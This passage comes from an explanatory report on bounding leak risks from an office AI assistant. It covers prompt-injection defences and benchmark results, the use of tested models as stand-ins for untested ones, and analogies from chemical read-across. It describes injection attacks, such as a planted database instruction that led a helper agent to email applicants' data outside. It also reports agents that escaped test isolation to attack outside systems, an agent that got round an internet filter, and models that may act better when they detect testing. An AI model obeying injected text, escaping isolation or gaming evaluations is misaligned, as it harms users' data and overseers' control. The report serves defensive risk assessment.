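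The firm could comply by letting the assistant search the web before it opens any contract, then switching off all outside communication for the rest of the session. Meta describes this kind of one-way switch. Meta published no test results with the rule and cautions that it doesn't cover an assistant's ordinary mistakes. Users may also approve a warning without reading it.

### What the restrictions cost

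Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. It hides attackers' instructions in the data that the tools return. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. Later tests by other researchers found a much larger drop in task completion.

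Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested a strict mode that also tracks indirect influences on data. The table compares their results with those for FIDES, which are simple averages over the four environments:

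| Design and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policy checks, Costa and colleagues | None, after manual review | 50% | 84%, undefended |
| CaMeL with policy checks, banking only, Garby and colleagues | None in the completed runs | 37.5% | 67% to 71%, CaMeL without checks |
| CaMeL in strict mode, Choi and colleagues | None of 108 | 36.5% | 86.5%, undefended |

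Costa and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic assistant with policy checks, because the basic assistant is no longer allowed to act once it reads anything untrusted. That comparison is useful for choosing between secure designs, but the fall from 84% to 50% is more relevant to a firm deciding whether to restrict its assistant at all.

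Some of the lost tasks are ones a cautious firm would not want the assistant to complete on its own. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. A design that prevents untrusted text from directing actions has to refuse these tasks or ask someone to approve them. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o, the model behind the FIDES figures in the table, sometimes confused the names of stored variables. A stronger reasoning model did better.

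Newer designs may have smaller drawbacks. Garby and colleagues built an assistant whose planning step can approve a specific use of untrusted data before it sees that data. It completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks replaced a file of payment instructions that the user had told the assistant to follow. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a different design that blocked all but one attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, with task completion comparable to CaMeL's. The benchmark counted that one attack as successful because the assistant quoted a review that mentioned another hotel, although it booked the right one.

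### Attacks that got past the designs

The table leaves out the result for CaMeL's normal mode. Choi and colleagues tried a new type of attack that passes off an attacker's content as trustworthy data, such as the name of a message's sender. The assistant still does the user's task but relies on false information. In normal mode, 23.1% of these attacks succeeded. The researchers traced this to a programming error that removed the "untrusted" label from some data, and reported it to CaMeL's designers.

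Garby and colleagues also found flaws in CaMeL's tracking. Secret information could influence a result that was not labelled secret, and part of the program ran untracked. They argue that such errors are hard to find because CaMeL's rules exist only as program code, with no formal proof that they work. Their own design has a computer-checked proof, but it still depends on the operator labelling data sources correctly.

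A more basic problem arises when one assistant calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave a coordinating assistant two helpers, one for a database and one for sending messages, and protected all three with CaMeL. The coordinator asked the database helper for details of job applicants, then included a summary in its request to the messaging helper. The messaging helper treated the whole request as coming from its user, including an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

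Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each assistant separately. None succeeded after Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the connection so that requests and untrusted data travelled separately. On another benchmark, applying CaMeL to each assistant reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and changing the connection reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 points and just under one point, so they may shrink as models improve.

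The remaining 0.2% is twice the office assistant's risk limit if every task contains an attack. The firm's summarising sub-model has no tools, so it can serve as the model that reads untrusted text. But if a supplier hides a complete assistant inside a plugin, the firm can't rely on the protections it gave its own assistant.

Most of these guarantees also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so they protect against hostile text returned by a search service but not against a hostile search service. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and CaMeL's planning model reads the descriptions before it writes its program. A firm that treats its search plugin as hostile therefore has to control the plugin's description.

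A test in *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumed that an attacker already controlled the main model. Limits outside the model stopped every attempt to send data out, but 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded in other ways. This offers some reassurance to a firm worried only about leaks, but not to one worried about unauthorised payments or deleted files.

Human approval is a weak fallback. In one of Choi and colleagues' attacks, coding assistants asked for permission before each command, as they do by default. But the explanations shown to users repeated the assistants' mistaken account of what had happened, so the harmful step looked safe.

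### Isolation failures in 2026

The most serious evidence against relying on isolation comes from AI developers' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

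OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its agents could not communicate freely with one another or attack outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. An operator may therefore learn from the victim that isolation has failed, and a log that shows no problems is poor evidence that the limits are working.

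Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The tests were meant to be contained, but the models could reach real systems. This kind of failure shows that a firm also has to check that the barrier it tested is the one in use, though it gives little evidence of how strong a correctly configured barrier would be.

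OpenAI had another failure in September, after strengthening its controls. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had relied on the filter to prevent such contact. It stopped the training run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

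The July incidents involved some of the most capable models available, in tests that called for hacking. The results from an office assistant's search plugin would normally put far less pressure on the firm's barriers. But a misconfigured barrier can fail without a skilled attacker, and a hostile supplier could use a capable model of its own, so the firm shouldn't assume that its isolation has a failure rate of zero.

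### A figure for the search plugin

To estimate how often the isolation fails, the firm tests it with a fake search service that attacks on every call. In each trial, the assistant uses this service for an ordinary task while it has access to realistic contracts. A recorder outside the assistant compares every outgoing query with the words in the employee's request. The firm counts an escape if the query contains anything else, or if contract text leaves by another route. Nobody has to judge whether a query gives away a secret, because the query builder is supposed to use only the words in the request.

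Suppose the firm runs 10,000 trials and finds no escapes. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the escape rate is 3 in 10,000. The firm assumes that the plugin is hostile in every task, even those in which the assistant never searches, so the bound on the plugin's leak rate is also 3 in 10,000 tasks, or 30% of the risk limit. A single escape would have raised the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

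The supplier can update the plugin without affecting this bound, because the trials tested the firm's barriers, not the plugin. But the firm has to repeat the trials if it changes the query builder, the network settings or the main model. It should also run a few trials in the live system, with harmless marked text in place of real contracts, to check that the settings match those used in the original trials.

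The bound covers only attacks like the ones tried. The rule of three treats each trial as a random draw from the attacks the system will meet, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. When Choi and colleagues tried 935 familiar attacks on an assistant with no added defences, about two succeeded, which would give an upper limit of roughly 0.7% on the success rate. Their new type of attack succeeded 49.1% of the time against the same assistant, about 70 times that limit.

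Testing a mixture of attacks can also hide a weakness to one of them. If the 10,000 trials consist of 20 types of attack with 500 trials each, the upper limit for any one type is 3/500, or 6 in 1,000. A hostile plugin could use the most effective type on every call, and the firm could then show only an upper limit six times its entire risk limit. To show an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for each type, it would need 200,000 trials.

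Repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one. Garby and colleagues ran each combination of task and attack three times. For the 47 combinations that posed a serious test, some models resisted all 141 attempts. The researchers based their confidence interval on the 47 combinations rather than the 141 attempts, and concluded that up to 7.6% of such attacks might still succeed. They found that the other 97 of the 144 combinations called for actions that the assistant's plan would never include. A firm that fills its trials with such easy attacks will get a low bound that is weak evidence about the hard ones.

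The firm should therefore have people who know how the barriers work try to get past them, and include their attacks in the trials. It also needs an argument from the design that covers the types of attack the testers forgot. If the query builder runs as a separate program with no access to documents, no wording in a search result can make it copy from a contract. The firm then needs the trials mainly to check that it has built and configured the program as intended. If the query builder is an AI model that can read the contracts, the firm has no such argument and can claim 3 in 10,000 only for the mix of attacks it tried.

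## Letting a tested model stand in for an untested one

The firm could bound the risk from its search plugin by testing the barriers around it, but this works less well for the summarising sub-model, which has to read confidential documents and write text that people will use. To lift the ban on summaries for clients, the firm needs a figure for how often the sub-model leaks confidential information, and so far it has tested only the main model. AI developers have the same problem when they release a smaller or updated model, and some solve it with results from a model they have already tested.

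### The argument and what it assumes

The argument is that if an untested model is no more capable than a tested one and has safeguards at least as strong, its risk is no higher. The untested model's risk is therefore acceptable if the tested model's is.

An estimate of an untested model's risk that starts from a stand-in's results is only as good as the tests that produced them. If testers tried only weak attacks on the stand-in, the estimate will be flawed for every model that relies on those results. The stand-in's risk should also be well below the acceptable limit, because an error in comparing the two models could hide a risk above that limit.

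The claim that the untested model is "no more capable" has to hold for the abilities that matter to the harm, and for the way people will use the model. Developers usually support it with benchmark scores, which cover only some abilities. A cheap model can also make up for weaker skills by being run several times. If a single call finds a flaw 30% of the time and the calls are independent, five calls will find it at least once 83% of the time. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its security agent, which calls the low-cost model 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times per report, was competitive with much larger models on the CyberGym benchmark, although the scores for rival models came from their own developers.

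The claim about safeguards needs its own evidence. A developer can put the same filter around two models, but training that teaches a large model to refuse harmful requests may not work as well on a small one.

The conclusion also depends on harm rising with capability and falling with safeguards, while everything else stays equal. This is plausible for help with building a weapon, because a model can't pass on knowledge it lacks, but less plausible for harms caused by carelessness. The number of users may also change, and a model with a lower risk per conversation could still cause more harm in total if many more people use it. For example, *Gemini 3 Flash*, Google's launch announcement for a fast, low-priced model, reports that the model became the default in the Gemini app for users worldwide.

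### The European code's conditions

In the EU's code of practice, Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out conditions for this argument. The chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models", so the firm doesn't have to follow it, but it can borrow the conditions.

Appendix 2.1 sets the conditions for using a model as a "safe reference model" for a given risk. The model must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the provider's report on it, unless the model was on the market before the chapter came out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the chapter to 10 July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code presumes this for a provider's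 own models, and for others if the provider has all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

The alternative for older models weakens the first step of the argument, because a model could qualify without having completed the code's assessment. The condition about knowledge is stricter, and a firm that uses its main model through a supplier's online service would probably fail it, since such a firm normally doesn't have the model's parameters.

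Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for treating the new model as "similarly safe or safer":

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light benchmark of general abilities and of abilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
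- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A firm can easily meet the condition about known differences if it hasn't tested for them. The firm has never measured how readily its sub-model follows planted instructions, so it knows of no difference from the main model. The code partly addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for missing information about the reference model, but it doesn't say how wide the margin should be or how to calculate it.

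A provider that meets the conditions doesn't have to commission independent outside evaluations for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the report. It still has to explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions, and the chapter contains no express exemption from internal evaluations. The exemptions therefore mainly reduce outside scrutiny, which is odd because outside evaluators are well placed to notice a difference between the models that the provider missed.

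If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows its risk to be unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Appendix 2.2 doesn't require the provider to withdraw the new model in the meantime. Six months is a long time for a model whose safety case relied mainly on that reference, especially when a provider can release several models in that time, as Google did with five Flash models between May and September 2026.

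### How many questions a score comparison needs

Suppose that the untested model answers 60% of 400 benchmark questions correctly and the stand-in answers 62%. The untested model looks slightly weaker, but 400 questions leave a lot of room for luck. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.62 × 0.38/400) ≈ 0.0345,

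or 3.45 percentage points. For a one-sided 95% upper limit, the tester adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed difference:

−2.0 + 1.645 × 3.45 ≈ +3.7 points.

The untested model could therefore be up to 3.7 points better than the stand-in. With 4,000 questions and the same percentages, the standard error falls to 1.09 points and the upper limit to −0.2 points. The upper limit reaches zero at about 3,200 questions.

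Testers can get a lower upper limit from a small benchmark by comparing the two models question by question. Many questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't show which is better. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the 400 questions, the upper limit falls from 3.7 points to about 1.7. This comparison requires the models' individual answers, which developers often don't publish.

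Another difficulty is that the code calls for equal or lower scores on every relevant benchmark. If a provider compares two equally good models on ten independent benchmarks, the new model has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on all ten. Some tolerance is unavoidable, but a tolerance of four points on each benchmark would also let through a model that really is better. The provider should choose the tolerance before seeing the scores.

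Small gains can also add up over a series of releases. If each model is allowed to be up to two points better than the one before it, the sixth could be ten points better than the first. Comparing every new model with the same fully tested reference prevents this.

### Google's Gemini models

Google DeepMind publishes a short document called a model card with each release, in which it explains how it uses tested models as stand-ins for untested ones. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets an alert threshold below each level. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the two a "safety buffer". If a tested model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level.

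Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) described Flash as "less capable" than the larger Gemini 3 Pro and relied on 3 Pro's results to assess severe risks. But Google also reported that Flash outperformed 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with a score of 78%. On MMMU Pro, which tests reasoning about images and text, Flash's 81.2% was "comparable" to 3 Pro's score.

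The higher coding score matters because 3 Pro had little safety margin in cybersecurity. It had already reached the alert threshold, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Flash's score doesn't show that it was better at hacking, but Google reported no hacking tests of Flash that would settle the question.

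In 2026 Google released five more Flash models. The comparisons in this table use the benchmarks for which Google published both models' scores:

| Model | Basis for the severe-risk assessment | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May) | 3.1 Pro's results, plus new cyber tests | Beat 3.1 Pro on 10 of 13 benchmark rows |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July) | 3.1 Pro's results | Beat 3.1 Pro on 1 of 9 rows, tied on 1 |
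| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July) | 3.1 Pro's results, plus new cyber tests | Beat 3.1 Pro on all 10 rows |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | Its own tests | Beat 3.1 Pro on situational awareness |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 3.7 Flash's results | Did worse than 3.7 Flash on multilingual safety |

The argument is strongest for Flash-Lite, though readers can't tell this from its own card. The benchmark table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) includes the previous Flash-Lite and two rival models but omits 3.1 Pro, whose results Google reused. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a card from the same month, includes the missing scores. Flash-Lite tied with 3.1 Pro at 54.2% on a coding benchmark and beat it by 1140 to 965 on a rating of knowledge work. It trailed on the other seven rows, in one case scoring 54.0% to 3.1 Pro's 73.8%.

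Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) acknowledges that the model "excels at agents and coding", but finds no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the areas covered by the safety framework. This claim is narrower than Google's earlier argument that a new model was less capable, and it can be true even if general scores rise. Google also ran extra cyber tests because earlier models had reached the alert threshold in that area.

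The same claim is harder to accept for 3.6 Flash. Machine learning research is one of the areas the framework covers, and 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind reported new tests only for cyber risks. The company may have had internal results showing that the gap didn't matter, and 3.1 Pro had been below the alert threshold for machine learning research. But a 21-point gain isn't minor, and 3.6 Flash would probably not meet the European code's benchmark condition on those published scores.

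Google then tested the next model directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no critical level but reached the alert thresholds for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate, usable information on every step of both CBRN scenarios. The model also beat 3.1 Pro on situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell that it is in a test, and performed about as well on stealth, the ability to act without being noticed.

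These results partly support Google's earlier conclusions. 3.7 Flash builds on 3.6 Flash and outscores it on most benchmarks, so if 3.7 Flash reached no critical level, 3.6 Flash probably hadn't either. But 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February, and a later Flash model was above it by August. The safety framework changed in April, so part of this difference may come from new thresholds or tests. Google's published results don't show whether 3.6 Flash was already above the alert threshold in July. Gains in situational awareness also make it riskier to apply one model's results to another, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

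In September, Google again relied on an earlier model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its assessment on 3.7 Flash and mentions no extra tests for cyber or CBRN risks, although 3.7 Flash had reached both alert thresholds, leaving little of the buffer. The new model also did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on an automated multilingual safety test, which Google called a slight regression. IntuitionLabs, a vendor whose review relies on other websites' figures, puts 3.8 Flash at 56.5% on the hard half of a bioinformatics benchmark, compared with the 43.5% that Google reported for 3.7 Flash. If the figures are comparable, the new model improved in a field close to CBRN risks.

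### Assuming a model is dangerous without proof

A developer can also be cautious and give an untested or borderline model the higher-risk classification. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. It acknowledged in the system card, a longer form of model card, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google has a similar category for models that it "cannot rule out" have reached a critical level. It initially placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this category for CBRN risks, but later analysis showed the model had not reached that level.

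OpenAI now applies the High classification to smaller models too. It first did so for its fast Instant series in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 Instant. Two months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified the flagship model, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna as High for cyber risks and for biology and chemistry, with safeguards adapted to each model. OpenAI kept that classification for the versions of Sol and Luna it released in August.

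This approach avoids the difficult comparison of capabilities. If Luna is weaker than its classification implies, OpenAI has spent too much on safeguards, and users may get more refusals than necessary. If Google wrongly judges a Flash model to be no riskier than its stand-in, it releases the model with too few tests or safeguards. But a High classification bounds the risk only if the model doesn't belong in OpenAI's higher category, Critical, and it offers protection only if the safeguards work, which OpenAI still needs tests to show.

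Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model from June 2026, cyber safeguards similar to those of two more capable models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but also reported four cyber evaluations of Sonnet 5 itself. The company says it had also run cyber evaluations of Sonnet 5's predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closer to using a tested model as a stand-in. It describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the danger of a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). But Anthropic also evaluated Opus 5 for new alignment problems before release.

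The firm could classify its sub-model just as cautiously, by assuming it obeys every planted instruction. But then it would have to isolate the sub-model and lose the client summaries it wanted to keep.

### Results from an earlier version

The closest stand-in is an earlier version of the same model. Large tests with human experts take weeks, and developers often keep training a model while the tests run. For o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in January 2025, OpenAI ran its expert red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants on a near-final version. OpenAI judged that the results still applied to the final version, which had the same base model and small improvements from further training. It ran all its other evaluations on the final model.

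For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind relied more heavily on an earlier version. It ran its full set of CBRN evaluations on "a similar earlier version", and outside testers also worked with an earlier version. Google then compared the final model's general abilities with the earlier one's, ran limited additional CBRN tests, and found no sufficient reason to repeat the full set. When it later used 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash, the CBRN assessment therefore involved two substitutions, first the earlier version for the final 3 Pro and then 3 Pro for Flash. Each may be reasonable, but the errors can add up, and the safety margin has to cover both.

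An earlier version of a model should be a good guide to what the final version knows, since a short final round of training adds little knowledge. It is a weaker guide to how the final version behaves, because developers often use late training to change what a model refuses or how it follows instructions. A brief check of the final version can detect only large changes. If testers try 300 planted instructions and the model obeys none, the rate at which it obeys them could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which is ten times the firm's risk limit. The firm should ask the sub-model's developer which version its safety results came from, since that may not be the version the firm runs.

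### Whether capability scores predict leaks

Google's argument is about harms that require skill. Its report on 3 Pro says that the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker. A low score is therefore some evidence of low risk, but a high score doesn't prove high risk.

Leaking a contract price takes hardly any skill, because the summarising sub-model only has to copy it into a summary that later goes to a client. A less capable model may be more likely to do this because it fails to recognise that the price is confidential. It may also be worse at distinguishing a document's contents from its user's instructions. But it might misunderstand a complicated planted instruction that a stronger model would carry out. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the leak rate, so the firm can't assume that a weaker sub-model is safer.

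Google's model cards give some indirect evidence that capability and safe behaviour don't always improve together. Between two generations of Flash-Lite, the score on a coding benchmark rose from 38.3% to 54.2%, and the result on an automated text-safety test improved by 8.1 percentage points. Between 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, Google reported better coding and office work but worse multilingual safety. The safety tests measure harmful content, not leaks, so the results show only that a developer can improve a model's skills without improving all of its safety results.

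A model's robustness also doesn't seem to follow from how capable it is overall. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, notes that Sonnet 5 is more robust than the more capable Opus in a few situations where the model acts on its own. This is a passing remark about a few scenarios, but it suggests that the ranking of models by robustness can change with the type of task.

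Results for a single model are more informative because its capability scores are the same for every attack. The assistant that Choi and colleagues tested resisted almost all of their familiar attacks but failed against nearly half of the new type, so its scores could not have predicted both results.

For the office assistant, the firm therefore has to use leak tests to show that the sub-model is no more likely to leak than the main model, rather than relying on its being no more capable. Chemical regulators ask for similarly relevant evidence when they accept one substance's test results in place of another's. The tests should cover accidental leaks and planted instructions separately, since the sub-model could leak less often by accident than the main model but be worse at resisting planted instructions.

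### A figure for the summarising sub-model

Suppose the firm has run its main model through 15,000 office tasks. Each task included at least one confidential document to summarize, and many contained planted instructions. The main model leaked in none of them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/15,000, or 2 in 10,000, on the main model's leak rate. To apply this bound to the sub-model, the firm multiplies it by a safety margin of 1.5, which gives 3 in 10,000 tasks, or 30% of the risk limit.

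The margin of 1.5 is only an illustration, and the firm would have to justify it. It could do so with attacks hard enough to make both models leak often. If the main model leaks in 100 of 1,000 such trials and the sub-model in 120, the sub-model's rate is 1.2 times as high. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is

√(1/100 − 1/1,000 + 1/120 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.128,

so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the ratio is 1.2 × *e*^(1.645 × 0.128) ≈ 1.48, just under the margin. If the sub-model had leaked 150 times, the limit would have been about 1.8, and the firm would have needed a larger margin.

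The firm would then have two upper limits, each of which may be wrong 5% of the time, so it can claim only about 90% confidence in the combined bound. It also has to assume that the ratio under hard attacks is at least as high as the ratio in ordinary work. If the sub-model resists attacks well but often copies prices into summaries by accident, the bound will be too low.

The bound also depends on how many of the main model's 15,000 tasks were relevant to the untested model's work. If only 3,000 had involved summarising, the upper limit for that work would be 1 in 1,000, which already equals the whole risk limit. Adding the margin would raise the bound to 1.5 in 1,000.

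The two models may also need different numbers of calls for the same task. The main model can read a long contract in one call, while the sub-model may have to summarise it in five parts. If each call has a leak rate of 3 in 10,000, the rate for the whole task could be as high as 15 in 10,000. The firm should therefore compare the models on complete tasks, with documents as long as those staff use. Even then, the figure covers only leaks that the sub-model causes by itself. Leaks that happen only when both models fail belong in the calculation for the whole system.

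Testing the sub-model directly would take 10,000 tasks without a leak to reach the same bound, while the comparison with hard attacks took 2,000 trials across both models. But direct testing needs no margin and no assumption about the ratio. Since the firm keeps a fixed copy of the sub-model on its own machines, the result would stay valid as long as it uses that copy in the same way. The stand-in makes more sense if the firm expects to replace the sub-model every few months, or needs a provisional figure while the longer test runs.

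Borrowing a result also means that the sub-model's bound changes whenever the main model's does. If the firm repeats the 15,000 tasks and finds one leak, the main model's bound rises to about 3.2 in 10,000 and the sub-model's to about 4.7 in 10,000. The firm can stop client summaries the same day and restore them once it has tested the sub-model directly, although the European code would allow a provider to wait six months before responding.

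## What chemicals, medical devices and reused software show about stand-ins

The bound on the risk from the firm's summarising sub-model depends on the main model being a good stand-in for it. Chemical and medical device regulators have accepted similar arguments for decades, and researchers have checked some of the results. Their findings help show when a stand-in is likely to mislead, as does the loss of a rocket that reused software from an older one.

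### How chemists argue that two substances are alike

In *read-across*, an assessor predicts the toxicity of an untested chemical (the target) from test results for similar chemicals (the sources). Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment in food*, call read-across the most common alternative to animal testing for filling gaps in safety data. They wrote the guidance for EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency.

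Assessors who use one chemical as a stand-in for another usually start by comparing their structures. A common measure, the Tanimoto index, divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number that at least one of them has. But two molecules can score highly and still differ in toxicity, because moving a single group of atoms may change how the body absorbs or breaks down the substance. Chemists call a large difference in effect between similar molecules an *activity cliff*. Assessors therefore also compare physical properties, behaviour in the body and, if they know it, the mechanism that causes the harm.

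The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reviews these arguments under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Under ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017), a company must show that the substances are structurally similar and explain why that similarity allows a prediction and why the remaining differences don't invalidate it. One accepted explanation is that the body turns both substances into the same compound, which alone causes the effect. Another is that the substances stay different but act in the same way. The company must make a separate case for each type of harm. Evidence that two chemicals irritate the skin equally, for example, does little to show whether they damage fertility.

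ECHA's experts score each element of the argument from 1 to 5, and every element generally needs at least a 3, so a clear account of the two structures can't make up for a badly run study of the source. One element is bias in choosing the source, because a company with several candidates may be tempted to pick the one with the mildest results. The firm could make the same mistake if it had leak results for four summarising models and borrowed the lowest figure.

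Bennekou and colleagues divide the work into six steps: defining the problem, describing the target, searching for sources, evaluating them, filling the gap and assessing the uncertainty. In the first step, before seeing the prediction, the assessor should decide how much uncertainty is tolerable. The assessor then rates the uncertainty of each later step as low, moderate or high. If the total uncertainty is too high, the assessor can look for more evidence, such as laboratory tests on cells. If that doesn't help, someone may have to test the target itself.

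### Turning similar results into a bound

An assessor with several sources has to combine their results, and the choice of method can matter more than the choice of sources. Suppose three tested chemicals have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with the target, and cause harm at doses of 1,200, 900 and 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The nearest source gives a prediction of 1,200. An average weighted by similarity gives

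(0.9 × 1,200 + 0.8 × 900 + 0.6 × 150)/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 822.

The worst case is 150. The EFSA guidance includes all three methods, but the first two give estimates rather than a worst case. If the target behaves like the third chemical, the weighted average is more than five times too high.

The worst case among the sources isn't automatically a bound, because the target could be more toxic than all of them. ECHA therefore accepts a worst-case argument only if there is reason to expect the target to have a weaker effect, such as evidence that less of it enters the bloodstream. Predictions are also more reliable when the target lies between tested chemicals than when it lies beyond them. If toxicity rises steadily with the length of a carbon chain, results for chains of four and eight atoms are a better guide to a chain of six than to one of twelve.

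A claim that a chemical is harmless needs stronger evidence than a claim that it is harmful, because wrongly calling a chemical harmful only leads to unnecessary caution. Bennekou and colleagues say that close similarity to chemicals that tests have shown to be harmless is good evidence of harmlessness, but a lack of similarity to known poisons is not. ECHA adds that typically no known mechanism supports a prediction of no effect, unless the substance never reaches the part of the body it could harm or doesn't interact with it.

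Regulators have also used read-across to show that a substance is dangerous. A report from the Nordic Council of Ministers examines isobutylparaben, a preservative that the EU identified as a substance of very high concern. Data were missing on whether exposure around birth harms sperm quality in rats, so regulators used results for a closely related preservative. A firm can likewise restrict a sub-model quickly if a close relative leaks, but it should ask for more evidence before relaxing restrictions on the grounds that a relative didn't leak.

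By comparison, the European code's conditions for a reference model include scores on lightweight benchmarks and the absence of known differences, but they don't include an explanation of how the harm arises.

### Predictions checked against tests

A difference between American and European law once let regulators check predictions of this kind. European companies had to submit a basic set of test results before selling a new chemical, while the EPA usually had to screen new chemicals from their structure and what it knew about similar ones. In a joint project with the European Commission, the agency's experts made predictions for 144 chemicals that companies had notified in Europe, and the project compared the predictions with the European test results (EPA, 1993). The experts drew on calculations as well as analogues, so the project did not test read-across alone.

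| Effect | Overall agreement | Hazardous chemicals that the experts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning from a single oral dose | 85% | 18 of 21 |
| Skin irritation | 82% | 8 of 22 |
| Eye irritation | 78% | 13 of 39 |
| Skin sensitisation (allergy) | 84% | 19 of 28 |

The overall agreement looks respectable because most of the chemicals were fairly harmless. Of the 142 chemicals with oral test results, 121 were not toxic enough for European authorities to classify. Someone who called all 142 "low" without looking at them would also have been right 85% of the time. The experts gave a "low" rating to 18 of the 21 chemicals that did need a classification, including two that authorities had labelled toxic if swallowed.

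For skin allergies, a prediction of no concern reduced the chance that a chemical was a sensitiser only from 20% to 15%. Of the 140 chemicals compared, 28 were classified as sensitisers, and so were 19 of the 127 that the experts raised no concern about. Positive predictions were more informative, since 9 of the 13 chemicals that the experts flagged were sensitisers. The project suggested that positive predictions might one day replace some tests, once their accuracy had been confirmed on a larger set of chemicals.

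For most chemicals, the experts had not commented on allergies, and the project counted this as a prediction of low concern. The comparison was harsh on the EPA's experts, because the agency did not routinely predict allergies or irritation. The same thing can easily happen with an AI component. If a supplier's safety report doesn't mention planted instructions, a hurried reader may take this omission as a sign that the supplier's model resists them.

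EPA had more practice at predicting general damage from repeated doses, and its errors there were less serious. It compared its predicted level of concern with the results of 28-day animal studies for 138 chemicals, and the two matched in 57% of cases. The study supported a higher level than predicted in 41 cases (30%) and a lower one in 14%. Of the 41 underestimates, 26 were off by just one level. EPA still concluded that it should consider requiring a repeated-dose test when it expected moderate or greater exposure.

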